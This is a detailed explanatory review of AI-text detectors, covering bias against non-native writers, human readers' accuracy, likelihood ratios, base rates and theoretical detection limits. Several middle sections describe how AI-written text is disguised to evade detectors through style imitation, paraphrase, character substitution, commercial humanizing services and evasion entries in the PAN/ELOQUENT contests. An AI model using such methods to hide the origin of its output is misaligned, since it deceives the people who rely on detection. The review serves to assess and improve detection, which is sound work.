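The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. Schnell describes how they ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13.

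The main cause seems to have been low perplexity, since a language model can easily predict text with a small vocabulary and familiar constructions. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI edits. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

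This is strong evidence against those seven detectors, but it doesn't show how a current one would perform. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) identifies one of the seven as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. This is apparently the RoBERTa detector that wrongly flagged 31–78% of human texts, depending on the genre, in Jabarian and Imas's tests. The TOEFL candidates and the eighth-graders also differed in age and had different tasks, so language may not explain the whole gap.

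Jiang and colleagues (not the team behind *Artificial Hivemind*) found the opposite. They built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate courses. Schnell reports that these detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native speakers. Some of their features were based on perplexity, so using perplexity does not make bias inevitable. The studies are compatible because Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on the kind of essay they tested, whereas Liang and colleagues tested general products on writers those products may not have been designed for.

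The admissions study is the best recent evidence on commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 and found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. But the detectors made so few errors that a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Applicants to a competitive master's programme are also likely to write more fluent English than many language students, and they had time to revise.

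Hadra and colleagues (2026) evaluated detectors for institutions that teach learners of English as a foreign language, with less reassuring results. According to Garland's *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), they found a pattern similar to Liang's and called current tools "unsuitable as authoritative arbiters of authorship". Garland's summary gives no figures for individual detectors, so it is hard to compare with the admissions study. Garland also argues that some false accusations are unavoidable when a group's writing overlaps with AI output.

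*Style as a Confound* (2026) tests 13 publicly available detectors for false positives on academic English by non-native writers. The detectors include Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, the GPT-2 detector and several simple measures of predictability. The paper doesn't test Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai or Turnitin, so a university that uses one of those products can't take the product's error rate from this study.

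Turnitin, which many universities use, has reported that its false-positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. If the company's own finding is right, a teacher who checks only one paragraph of a student's essay could introduce a bias that checking the full essay would avoid.

Besides second-language writers, autistic writers may also be at risk of being wrongly flagged. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI's. A detector with an overall false-positive rate of 1% could have a much higher rate for such a group. For example, if the rate were 15% for 5% of the writers and 0.3% for everyone else, the overall rate would still be about 1%.

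### Most readers do little better than guessing

People without a detector usually do badly. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), 4,600 participants judged which online self-descriptions an AI had written. Their accuracy was close to 50%, even when they were paid for correct answers. They agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would predict, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas about how AI writes. But they didn't all interpret grammatical errors the same way, with some seeing them as a sign of a poor AI and others of a fallible person.

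*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) lists other discouraging results. Training raised readers' accuracy on GPT-3 text to only about 55%. Poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and rated the AI-written poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

Readers can mistake readability for a sign of human writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one human and one AI-generated. They tended to assume that a person had written whichever text was easier to read, but they found the human text easier in only about 30% of pairs. This tendency was weaker among participants who received feedback on their answers.

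Professional readers can do better. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely each of 100 essays was to be AI-written. GPTZero had labelled half of the essays "AI" and half "human". The officers scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, but the true origin of the essays was unknown, so the score measures agreement with GPTZero. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The officers also gave much lower quality marks to essays they thought were "very likely AI", so a wrong guess could have harmed an honest applicant.

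### Readers who use AI to write

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found a small group of readers who were as good as the best detector. They hired native English speakers to judge articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, mixed with AI-written articles with the same titles. Four of the first five people they hired rarely or never used language models for writing. These four caught 57% of the articles by GPT-4o but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average.

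The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience. Without training or feedback, the five experienced readers caught an average of 93% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human-written ones.

The table combines three experiments with undisguised articles by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, a later OpenAI model. The majority vote is the answer that at least three of the five experienced readers gave.

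| Reader or detector | AI articles missed, of 90 | Human articles wrongly flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experienced readers | 1 | 0 |
| Each experienced reader alone | 2 to 29 | 2 to 12 |
| Pangram | 0 | 1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 5 | 1 |
| GPTZero | 8 | 0 |
| Binoculars | 10 | 0 |
| RADAR | 70 | 1 |

The free detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did not fail as the old RoBERTa detector did. RADAR, which is also free, missed every article by Claude and o1-pro.

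The group was much more reliable than some of its members. One reader missed 25 of the 30 articles by o1-pro because that reader took their slang and contractions as signs of human writing. Another wrongly flagged nine of 30 human articles in the experiment with Claude. An editor who asks one colleague who "can always tell" can't know whether that colleague is as unreliable as these two readers.

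### What the experienced readers noticed

The readers had to explain every decision. Just over half of the explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", and about a third mentioned sentence structure. Typical signs of AI were lists of exactly three items and the pattern "not only … but also".

Some signs came from how the articles quoted and named people. In AI articles, the quoted experts all tended to speak in the same formal voice as the article. Human journalists used shorter, more varied quotations and repeated "says" freely, while the models tended to use verbs such as "notes" and "explains". One reader looked for invented names; "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

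The inexperienced readers relied on weaker signs. They suspected any unusual or "fancy" word and thought that people wrote more grammatically than AI, although the human articles contained more errors. They also took neutral writing as a sign of AI, which caused many of their false positives. The newspaper editor likewise thought a machine had written the footbridge report because it lacked emotion.

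The signs that experienced readers rely on can also mislead them. When they mistook human writing for AI writing, 31% of their explanations cited vocabulary, usually because the writer had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". The signs also go out of date. All three models are now old, and a newer one may overuse different words and names.

These results come from five people, chosen because their background resembled that of one excellent reader. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites research finding that merely seeing a mix of human and AI text online did not improve detection. Editing AI text for a living may teach people more than occasionally reading it does. But several of these readers' best signs, such as quotations and invented names, seldom occur in inspection reports, so an editor would need to test such readers on those reports before relying on them.

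### What an accuracy figure has to state

A claim that a detector is "99% accurate" means little unless readers also know the detector's version and threshold, the genre and length of the texts, which models generated the AI text, and who wrote the human text.

The version matters because makers can change a detector without notice, so Epoch AI specifies that its 2026 test of imitated styles used the versions available in June. The description of the genre should include the language. On a multilingual collection of non-English texts, Visokay and colleagues found that the free EditLens detector caught only 36% of the AI texts and the commercial Pangram 4 caught 71%.

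The choice of AI model can change a result just as much, and an average across several models hides these differences. In experiments by Russell and colleagues, GPTZero caught all 30 articles by GPT-4o but missed seven of the 30 by o1-pro.

A detector can also score higher when the test texts resemble its training data. The free EditLens detector caught 90% of fully AI-written English texts across the collections that Visokay and colleagues used. When they left out texts from the same source as its training data, the figure fell to 73%.

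In the admissions study, GPTZero 3.9 wrongly flagged 0.1–0.3% of 250–500-word essays by applicants to one American public policy programme between 2020 and 2022, counting only "AI" labels with high confidence. Those details are enough to specify a false-positive rate, but a false-negative rate would also require naming the AI model that wrote the text.

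## What happens when someone disguises the origin

Most of the error rates so far come from AI text that nobody had tried to disguise. But a contractor billing for a footbridge inspection that never took place would have good reason to hide a chatbot's part in the report. Researchers have tested several kinds of disguise. In style imitation, the AI text imitates a particular person's writing. Paraphrase and translation change the wording but keep most of the meaning. Character changes replace letters with others that look the same. A person can also edit the AI text by hand, and the systems entered in PAN's 2025 contest on texts of mixed origin rarely recognised text edited this way.

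### Imitations of 99 authors

Epoch AI measured how much style imitation weakens three commercial detectors. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, all written before 2022 and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author on the same topic, one imitating the author's style and one in response to a plain request, for a total of 297 passages of each kind. Epoch AI counted a passage as detected only if the detector clearly labeled it "AI".

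| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain AI, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (0.7%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations, missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations of fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

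The plain passages came from the same models and covered the same topics, so the imitation must account for nearly all of the misses. The detectors missed about a quarter of the imitations in scientific writing, which is the closest of the three genres to an inspection report. They caught almost every plain AI passage in that genre, so scientific prose is not in itself hard to classify.

Detection rates also varied by model. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only four of Claude's. Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's most often, 13 out of 33. With only 33 passages in each group, these rates could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

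Some of the misses were imitations labelled "mixed", 12 by Pangram and six by GPTZero. Counting these as catches would lower GPTZero's miss rate from 10.8% to 8.8%, and Pangram's by more. It would add no false positives, because neither detector labelled a human passage "mixed", whereas it did add some in Isley and colleagues' admissions essays.

Epoch AI tested only one kind of disguise, at one passage length, and did not test paraphrasing or human editing. The imitated writers were also well known, so their work was probably in the models' training data. Imitating an engineer whose reports were never published might be harder. The 495 human passages included five from each author, which makes the two perfect scores on human text a little less impressive than if every passage had come from a different author.

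QuillBot's detector did much worse. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had a language model rewrite 991 AI-generated answers in the styles of 55 named authors, and the detector's median score fell from 100% AI to 0%. For ten of the imitated authors, every rewrite scored 0%, but for six others the average stayed above 50%. Ameen and colleagues had no ordinary rewrites for comparison, so the rewriting itself may have lowered the scores more than the imitation did. They also didn't check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

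### A best score of 0.99 and a miss rate of 63%

PAN runs its detection competition together with ELOQUENT, a workshop whose entrants try to produce AI text that detectors will miss. In 2025 the ELOQUENT entrants worked from summaries of 22 human texts, including the Maastricht Treaty extract, and supplied 285 disguised texts. Bevendorff and colleagues report that the best of PAN's 24 detectors had a mean score of 0.99, but that detectors missed texts in the hardest disguised set about 63% of the time.

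Both figures can be true because the 0.99 is one detector's score and the 63% is an average over all of them. If 24 detectors each judge 22 texts, a 63% miss rate means about 330 wrong judgments out of 528. Even if the winner made none of them, the other 23 would only need to miss 65% on average to reach that total. The winner did do well on ELOQUENT's texts, where most entries scored between 0.7 and 0.8.

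The two figures also cover different texts. The 0.99 is an average over 11 collections, several of which contained ordinary essays, news or fiction. It combines five performance measures and is not the share of correct answers. The 63% comes from a single set of 22 texts. Detectors missed only 8% of the easiest disguised set.

An editor with an untested detector has no reason to expect it to perform as well as the winner. Even the winner missed 42% of the texts that PAN's organisers had run through a paraphrasing program, although none of their other alterations affected it. Many of those paraphrases contained long runs of stray spaces and punctuation, so a human reader would have noticed something was wrong. Several alterations worked better against the ten best detectors than against the whole field. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a hint that those ten had adapted too closely to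 their training data.

### Results from 2026

The models in PAN's 2026 task had instructions to mimic a specific human author, and the test set included alterations that the organisers had not announced. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, describes the detector that came second, with a mean score of 0.974 on the main test and 0.911 on ELOQUENT's disguised texts. Its accuracy, adjusted for cases it left undecided, fell from 0.962 on the main test to 0.844 on the disguised texts.

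Condrey (2026) reports in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* that the seventh-place detector scored lower on the 2026 test (0.891) than on the 2025 test (0.979). The 2026 texts were probably harder, but the detector may also have had an advantage on the 2025 test because PAN had reused some of the 2025 news texts for training.

Imitation evidently does not defeat every detector. But PAN's entrants had training examples of such imitations, and the test texts came from the same genres, and an investigator can't count on either.

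### Commercial rewriting services

Companies also sell services that rewrite AI text so that detectors will label it human. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested 11 of these services on 33 AI-written texts in October 2026. Seven commercial detectors scored the results, with 1 meaning certainly human. The average score ranged from 0.13 for the least effective service to 0.96 for the most effective.

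The rewriting often damaged the facts. Of the 20 texts that contained numbers, names or phrases in quotation marks, 35–65% had at least one of these items changed or dropped, depending on the service. Many of the quoted phrases were sample wording rather than anyone's speech. The range was 11–58% when only numbers and names were counted.

An examiner can look for this kind of damage. If the footbridge report gives a cable diameter or a witness's name that differs from the one in the inspection log, the editor should ask how the error arose. People miscopy figures too, so the error alone wouldn't show that software had rewritten the report.

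Rewriting can also make detectors disagree. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) measured agreement between Pangram and GPTZero with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On texts from 2023 to 2025, kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.22 after rewriting. A kappa of 0.54 means that the two detectors also disagreed fairly often about texts that no service had rewritten, so disagreement is not a reliable sign of disguise.

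The rewrites also had lower average lexical diversity than the originals (0.61, down from 0.70) and a smaller share of long words (14%, down from 18%). High lexical diversity was one of the clearest marks of AI text in Shan, Lee and Hao's comparison, so a classifier that relied on it could miss the rewritten versions. Part of the fall in lexical diversity is due to length, because the rewrites averaged 229 words and the originals 180.

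### Retraining on disguised text

Adding disguised texts to a detector's training data may be enough to counter the disguise. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, although they were competing to evade detectors. They produced texts with the disguise that had won in 2025. A detector trained only on PAN's 2025 data missed 57–99% of them, depending on which model had written the text. A detector trained on disguised examples missed at most 2.5% and wrongly flagged up to 4% of human texts.

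This is a very large recovery, but it did not extend to new kinds of disguise. Two that Galat and Rizoiu (2026) developed still got past a retrained detector 65% and 85% of the time. Adding similar human writing to the training data didn't help against the second, whose success rate rose slightly from 80% to 85%. These rates come from one model writing on 20 topics, so they may not hold for technical reports.

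Most of the disguises that beat the retrained detector failed against detectors trained only on PAN's data, and vice versa. Running two detectors with different training data can therefore catch texts that one alone would miss. This isn't a complete defence, because one disguise beat the retrained detector 65% of the time and the PAN-only detectors at least 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tested detectors on official prose, which is closer to an inspection report. They took 92 passages by US federal agencies, had language models redraft them, and ran the drafts through a freely available rewriting model. They then set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the human originals.

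| Detector | Rewritten AI text flagged |
|---|---|
| Jev | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 20% |
| RoBERTa | 20% |
| Binoculars | 8% |
| RADAR | 5% |

RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing program, yet it flagged the rewritten AI text no more often than the human originals. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, did best by a wide margin without training specific to this task. But at the more usual threshold of 0.5, it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. Setting the thresholds in the table also required knowing which test passages were human. An editor wouldn't know that, and would probably get worse results.

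Retraining a detector works well against disguises its builders have seen, but is much less reliable against others. An examiner should record the detector's version and keep the exact text, because a later version may detect a disguise the current one misses.

### Hiding a personal style or faking a machine's

An engineer who leaks a report may disguise their writing so that colleagues don't recognise the style. PAN's 2025 test included 72 texts by volunteers who had described their neighbourhoods while trying to hide how they normally write. Detectors still judged most of these texts to be human. But the volunteers wrote before chatbots existed and were not trying to sound like a machine, so the result is weak evidence of how detectors would judge text by someone who deliberately copies a chatbot's style. Hiding a personal style could also make a comparison with the engineer's known reports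 unreliable.

Someone might also want a genuine report to look machine-written, perhaps to discredit the engineer. The federal passages offer a partial test, because the language models had redrafted the human originals in an exaggerated chatbot style. Many readers would probably suspect a machine, but with the same thresholds as before, Binoculars flagged only 5% of these drafts and Fast-DetectGPT 8%, while Jev flagged 73%.

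A model had reworded those drafts, so flagging them would have been correct. They don't show how often a detector would flag a person who imitated a chatbot by hand. A simpler way to discredit the engineer would be to have a chatbot polish the report and circulate that version. GPTZero counts polished text as AI text, so its label could mislead readers about who inspected the bridge. If the report reached the newspaper through someone who wanted to discredit it, the editor should test the engineer's own copy.

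### How to report a "human" verdict

How strongly a "human" verdict supports human authorship depends on how likely the detector was to catch the machine text that someone might plausibly have used. The likelihood ratios below show this. Each is the second column divided by the third.

| Detector and AI text | Human texts judged human | AI texts missed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, plain AI text | 100% | 0.7% | About 150 |
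| GPTZero, all imitations | 100% | 10.8% | About 9 |
| GPTZero, scientific imitations | 100% | 24.2% | About 4 |
| Average PAN 2025 entry, hardest disguised set | 85% | 63% | About 1.4 |

The figure of 150 is very rough because it rests on only two missed passages. Even so, a "human" verdict from the same detector is far weaker evidence if the writer may have used imitation, and it provides almost no evidence against the hardest disguise. An examiner should therefore treat a "human" verdict as weak evidence when the writer had a motive to hide the use of AI.

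It would be just as wrong to treat a "human" verdict as a sign of clever disguise. If an editor also takes an "AI" verdict as proof of guilt, neither result can clear an honest engineer. Any suspicion of disguise needs separate evidence, such as an invoice from a rewriting service or figures that don't match the inspection log.

The examiner's report should name the detector and its version, give the miss rates for plain and disguised text, and say which of these is relevant and why. For the footbridge report, it might read:

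GPTZero's May 2026 version labelled this inspection report "human". In a test on passages of about 500 words, that version missed under 1% of plain AI text but 24% of AI imitations of scientific authors. We know of no error rate for disguised inspection reports. The writer stood to gain by hiding any use of AI, so the "human" label is only weak evidence that they didn't use it.

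## Turning a result into a strength of evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change the editor's mind about the footbridge report, but the editor also needs an estimate of how likely the report was to be AI-written before considering that finding. An "AI" label is more likely to be a mistake if almost no engineers use chatbots for inspection reports than if half of them do.

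### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule combines the starting point with the finding. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

If 1% of reports are AI-written, the odds that a random one is AI-written are 1 to 99. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

For a detector's flag, the likelihood ratio is its sensitivity (the share of AI-written texts that it flags) divided by its false-positive rate. In Schnell's example, a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so the ratio is 95 / 5 = 19. The table shows what happens when this detector runs on 10,000 texts.

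| Base rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% |
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, or 16%, and even odds become 19 to 1, or 95%. The detector is equally good in both cases, but most of its flags are wrong when AI text is rare.

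The editor seldom knows the base rate. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of about 24% is for web pages, not inspection reports. The editor can instead give the answer for several base rates. At 10%, for example, 68% of this detector's flags would be correct. The editor could also start with higher odds because of other evidence, such as an invoice from a rewriting service. But if the suspicion came from the report's even tone, using that tone both to raise the starting odds and as a finding would wrongly count the same evidence twice.

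A score of "98% AI" has the same problem. Suppose the detector's maker tested it on equal numbers of human and AI texts, and 98% of the texts with this score were AI-written. The likelihood ratio for the score is 98 / 2 = 49. With a base rate of 1%, the odds that AI wrote the text are 49 to 99, or a chance of only 33%.

### No false positives in 495 passages

A measured false-positive rate of zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite. Two of the three detectors in Epoch AI's test flagged none of the 495 human passages, but their true rates could be above zero. If the true rate is *r* and the passages are independent, the chance of no false positives is (1 − *r*)⁴⁹⁵, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 0.6%.

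The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of this limit. When an event never occurs in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 / *n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants, and warns that seeing no harm in a trial doesn't show a drug is harmless.

For 495 passages, the limit is 3 / 495, or 0.6%. But Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors and acknowledges that the passages are not fully independent. If a detector that misjudges one of an author's passages would also misjudge the other four, the test has only 99 independent cases, and the limit rises to 3 / 99, or 3%.

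The next table applies both limits to 10,000 texts, 1% of them AI-written. It assumes a sensitivity of 90%, about what the two detectors achieved on imitations of particular authors.

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | About 150 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| 3% | About 30 | 90 | 300 | 23% |

These are pessimistic limits, not best estimates. The test result would also fit a true false-positive rate of 0.01%, in which case about 99% of the flags would be correct. A larger test could narrow the range. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the editor would need to test about 3,000 inspection reports by different engineers and get no false positives.

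### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Many methods give a score instead of a label, and the size of a score may mean very little. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains that a method can rank pairs of texts correctly while greatly overstating the strength of the evidence. It compares this to weather forecasting. If it rains on only 60% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster needs to adjust the figures.

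This adjustment is called calibration. The analyst runs the method on texts of known origin that resemble those in the case, and usually fits the formula

ln(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

With invented values of −2 for α and 4 for β, a score of 0.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. A score of 0.9 gives a ratio of e^1.6, or about 5.

Barlow and colleagues note that long or repetitive texts can make uncalibrated results look too strong. They devised two corrections for one authorship method, neither of which needs calibration texts, and tested them on 15 collections. The better correction beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. These corrections could help when an examiner can't find enough matching texts for calibration, but the method tests whether two texts share an author and does not detect AI.

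Calibration also has to account for length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that a threshold meant to give Binoculars a false-positive rate of 5%, set on texts of 200 tokens, wrongly flagged 29% of human texts of 10 tokens. Even if the detector caught every AI text, a flag on such a short text would have a likelihood ratio of only 100 / 29, or 3.4, instead of 20. For a simpler detector based on word probabilities, the rate fell to 1%, so an examiner can't guess which way the error will go. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average rate at 5%.

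### Why the three cues don't multiply

Suppose each of the editor's three cues has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a machine. If the cues were independent, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Independence here means that human texts with one cue are no more likely than other human texts to have the next, and the same is true of AI texts.

Three cues may all follow from a text's genre, and multiplying their ratios then overstates the evidence. Imagine a collection in which 90% of the AI texts and 30% of the human texts are formal reports. Every formal report has all three cues, and no other text has any. Each cue then has a ratio of 90 / 30 = 3, and so do all three together, because they always occur in the same texts. If AI wrote 10% of the texts, one with all three cues has a 25% chance of being AI-written, but multiplying the ratios would give 75%.

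Even the ratio of 3 comes entirely from the genre. The editor already knew that the document was an inspection report, so the base rate should be the share of inspection reports that are AI-written. All the formal reports in the imaginary collection have the cues, whether a person or an AI wrote them, so finding the cues multiplies the odds by 1.

Real reports are less uniform, and one cue might add a little to another. The correct formula allows for this:

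combined ratio = *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

- *L*₁ is the ratio for an even register.
- *L*₂ is the ratio for a single explanation, counting only texts with an even register.
- *L*₃ is the ratio for a lack of emotion, counting only texts with both other cues.

The editor could avoid the separate steps by counting how many engineers' reports and how many models' reports have all three cues.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) similarly argues that, in science, AI-generated exhibits do not strengthen a case in proportion to their number.

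### Combining measurements that overlap

Analysts can measure how much a further test adds. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, compared pairs of blog posts from 2,287 authors, using five measures of style and two kinds of embedding. The scores were correlated, so they did not multiply them. They instead used a formula that gives each score a weight:

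ln(combined ratio) = α + β₁*s*₁ + β₂*s*₂ + … + βₙ*s*ₙ

If two scores contain the same information, the formula can split the weight between them instead of counting that information twice. Ghatpande and colleagues judged the results by a measure that is 0 for perfect evidence and 1 for uninformative evidence.

| Measures used | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best single measure of style | 0.471 |
| Best combination of style measures (three of them) | 0.440 |
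| All five style measures | 0.441 |
| Best combination of style measures and embeddings | 0.325 |

Adding more style measures to the best one hardly helped, while adding embeddings helped much more, probably because they captured something different. But for one pair of posts by different people, even the best combination gave a misleading ratio of about 65 in favour of a single author.

Combining detectors can make results worse. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to combine the score from Fast-DetectGPT with the labels of other detectors, allowing for the fact that some texts are hard for every detector. On 32,000 texts, this raised the chance of ranking a random AI text above a random human one from 0.600 for Fast-DetectGPT alone to 0.664. On texts unlike those used to set up the method, however, it lowered that chance from 0.922 to 0.889.

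Two detectors' mistakes are sometimes nearly independent, as they were for the free EditLens detector and Binoculars on old web pages. An examiner could multiply their false-positive rates for such pages, but would need to check independence again for inspection reports.

### The best any detector could do

Some researchers have worked out limits that apply to every detector, however well its makers design it. In an imaginary world with only three possible inspection reports, engineers and a language model produce them with these probabilities:

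| Report | Engineers | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The total variation distance between the two sources is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(human) − P(AI)| = ½ × 0.8 = 0.4

A distance of 0 means that the sources are identical, and 1 means that no text could come from both. A detector that flags only report C catches 60% of the model's reports and wrongly flags 20% of the engineers'. The gap of 40 percentage points equals the total variation distance, and no detector can do better than that. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, express the limit as

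sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + TV

A detector can therefore catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the distance (TV) is at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues also show that the chance of ranking a random AI text above a random human one can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.82 in the example.

Schnell gives the lowest possible error rate for equal numbers of human and AI texts as ½(1 − TV), which is 30% here. Better software can't remove this error because both sources can produce all three reports. The editor could be certain that a machine wrote a text only if no person could have written it.

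Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to become harder as models get better at imitating people. As evidence, they estimated the distance between human web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2. There are too many possible texts to count, so they merged the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The larger models' output was closer to human text.

This is weak evidence about current chatbots, whose further training seems to move their grammar away from people's. A detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate can't exceed the distance, so its results also set a minimum for the distance. The detectors in Epoch AI's test caught nearly all the plain AI text and flagged few or no human passages, so the distance for those texts must be close to 1. The imitations they missed fit the theory better, since imitating a writer is a way to reduce the distance.

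### Does more text solve the problem?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that small differences add up across samples. In the imaginary world, if one source produced two independent reports, the distance measured over pairs of reports would be 0.56 instead of 0.4, and the lowest possible error rate would fall from 30% to 22%. If the two sources differ at all, the distance approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

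The number of samples needed for detection is roughly proportional to 1 / TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number. At a distance of 0.1, even the best detector, given one random human text and one random AI text, would correctly tell which is which only about 60% of the time. Reliable detection would take on the order of a hundred independent samples.

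In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its ranking score from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is surprisingly large, because if the scores followed a bell curve, two equally informative passages would raise 0.73 to only about 0.81. The way they constructed the pairs may have contributed.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times, and sentences within one document are related. Chakraborty and colleagues' own formula requires more samples when they are more strongly related.

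Schnell points out that the two arguments are compatible. More text can't make the best possible detector worse, but it doesn't necessarily bring the error close to zero. Ten extra pages of standard phrases that engineers and models both use would add little evidence. Length does help in practice, though. *How Short Is Too Short?* estimates that a detector using only word probabilities would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI texts. The footbridge report is several times that long.

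### Garland's argument from the diversity of writers

Sadasivan and Chakraborty's calculations treat human writing as a single source. Garland starts from the fact that people write differently and that an examiner often doesn't know how a particular person writes. Some people's usual style may be very close to a model's.

Suppose that a group of writers are all within a distance δ of AI text. By Sadasivan and colleagues' limit, the false-positive rate for each of them is at least the detector's sensitivity minus δ. Other writers' rates can't be below zero, so

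average false-positive rate ≥ share of writers in the group × (sensitivity − δ)

In Garland's example, the writing of 10% of students is within 0.05 of AI text, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80%. The average false-positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, or 750 false flags for 10,000 honest essays. Garland also considers a university that promises every student a false-positive rate of 1% or less. If the student whose writing is closest to AI text is 0.05 away, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

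The mathematics is correct and applies to any detector that examines a single text without other information. But the 10% and the 0.05 are assumptions, which Garland chose to give false-positive rates similar to some published ones. Garland says that nobody has measured either value.

Garland offers two reasons to think the values are plausible, and both are weak. One is that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays in Liang and colleagues' study, but the formula gives only a minimum, and a bad detector can do far worse. A program that tossed a coin would flag half of all human texts, even if none resembled AI writing. Jiang and colleagues' detectors for GRE essays separated human from AI text almost perfectly, so the two can't have overlapped much in that collection.

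The other reason is that estimates of the distance between AI text and human text as a whole are fairly small. Garland treats these estimates as an upper limit on the distance for the students whose writing is closest to AI text, but even those students can be further from AI text than the group's combined writing is. Suppose that one student writes only report A, another writes only report B, and a model writes each half of the time. The students' combined writing is identical to the model's, yet each student is at a distance of 0.5. Garland acknowledges in an appendix that the distance for a group's combined writing can be smaller than the average distance for its members.

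The same example supports a different part of Garland's case. A detector with no information about which student it was testing would have to flag the two students' reports, on average, as often as the model's. A group can therefore face a high false-positive rate even if none of its members writes like a machine.

### How large is the overlap?

Measured error rates can test Garland's assumptions. Rearranging the formula gives

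share of writers in the group ≤ average false-positive rate / (sensitivity − δ)

With Garland's δ of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.6% means at most 0.7% of writers are that close to AI text. The more cautious rate of 3% raises the limit to 3.5%. Both are well below Garland's 10%, so the overlap was probably small among the writers Epoch AI tested.

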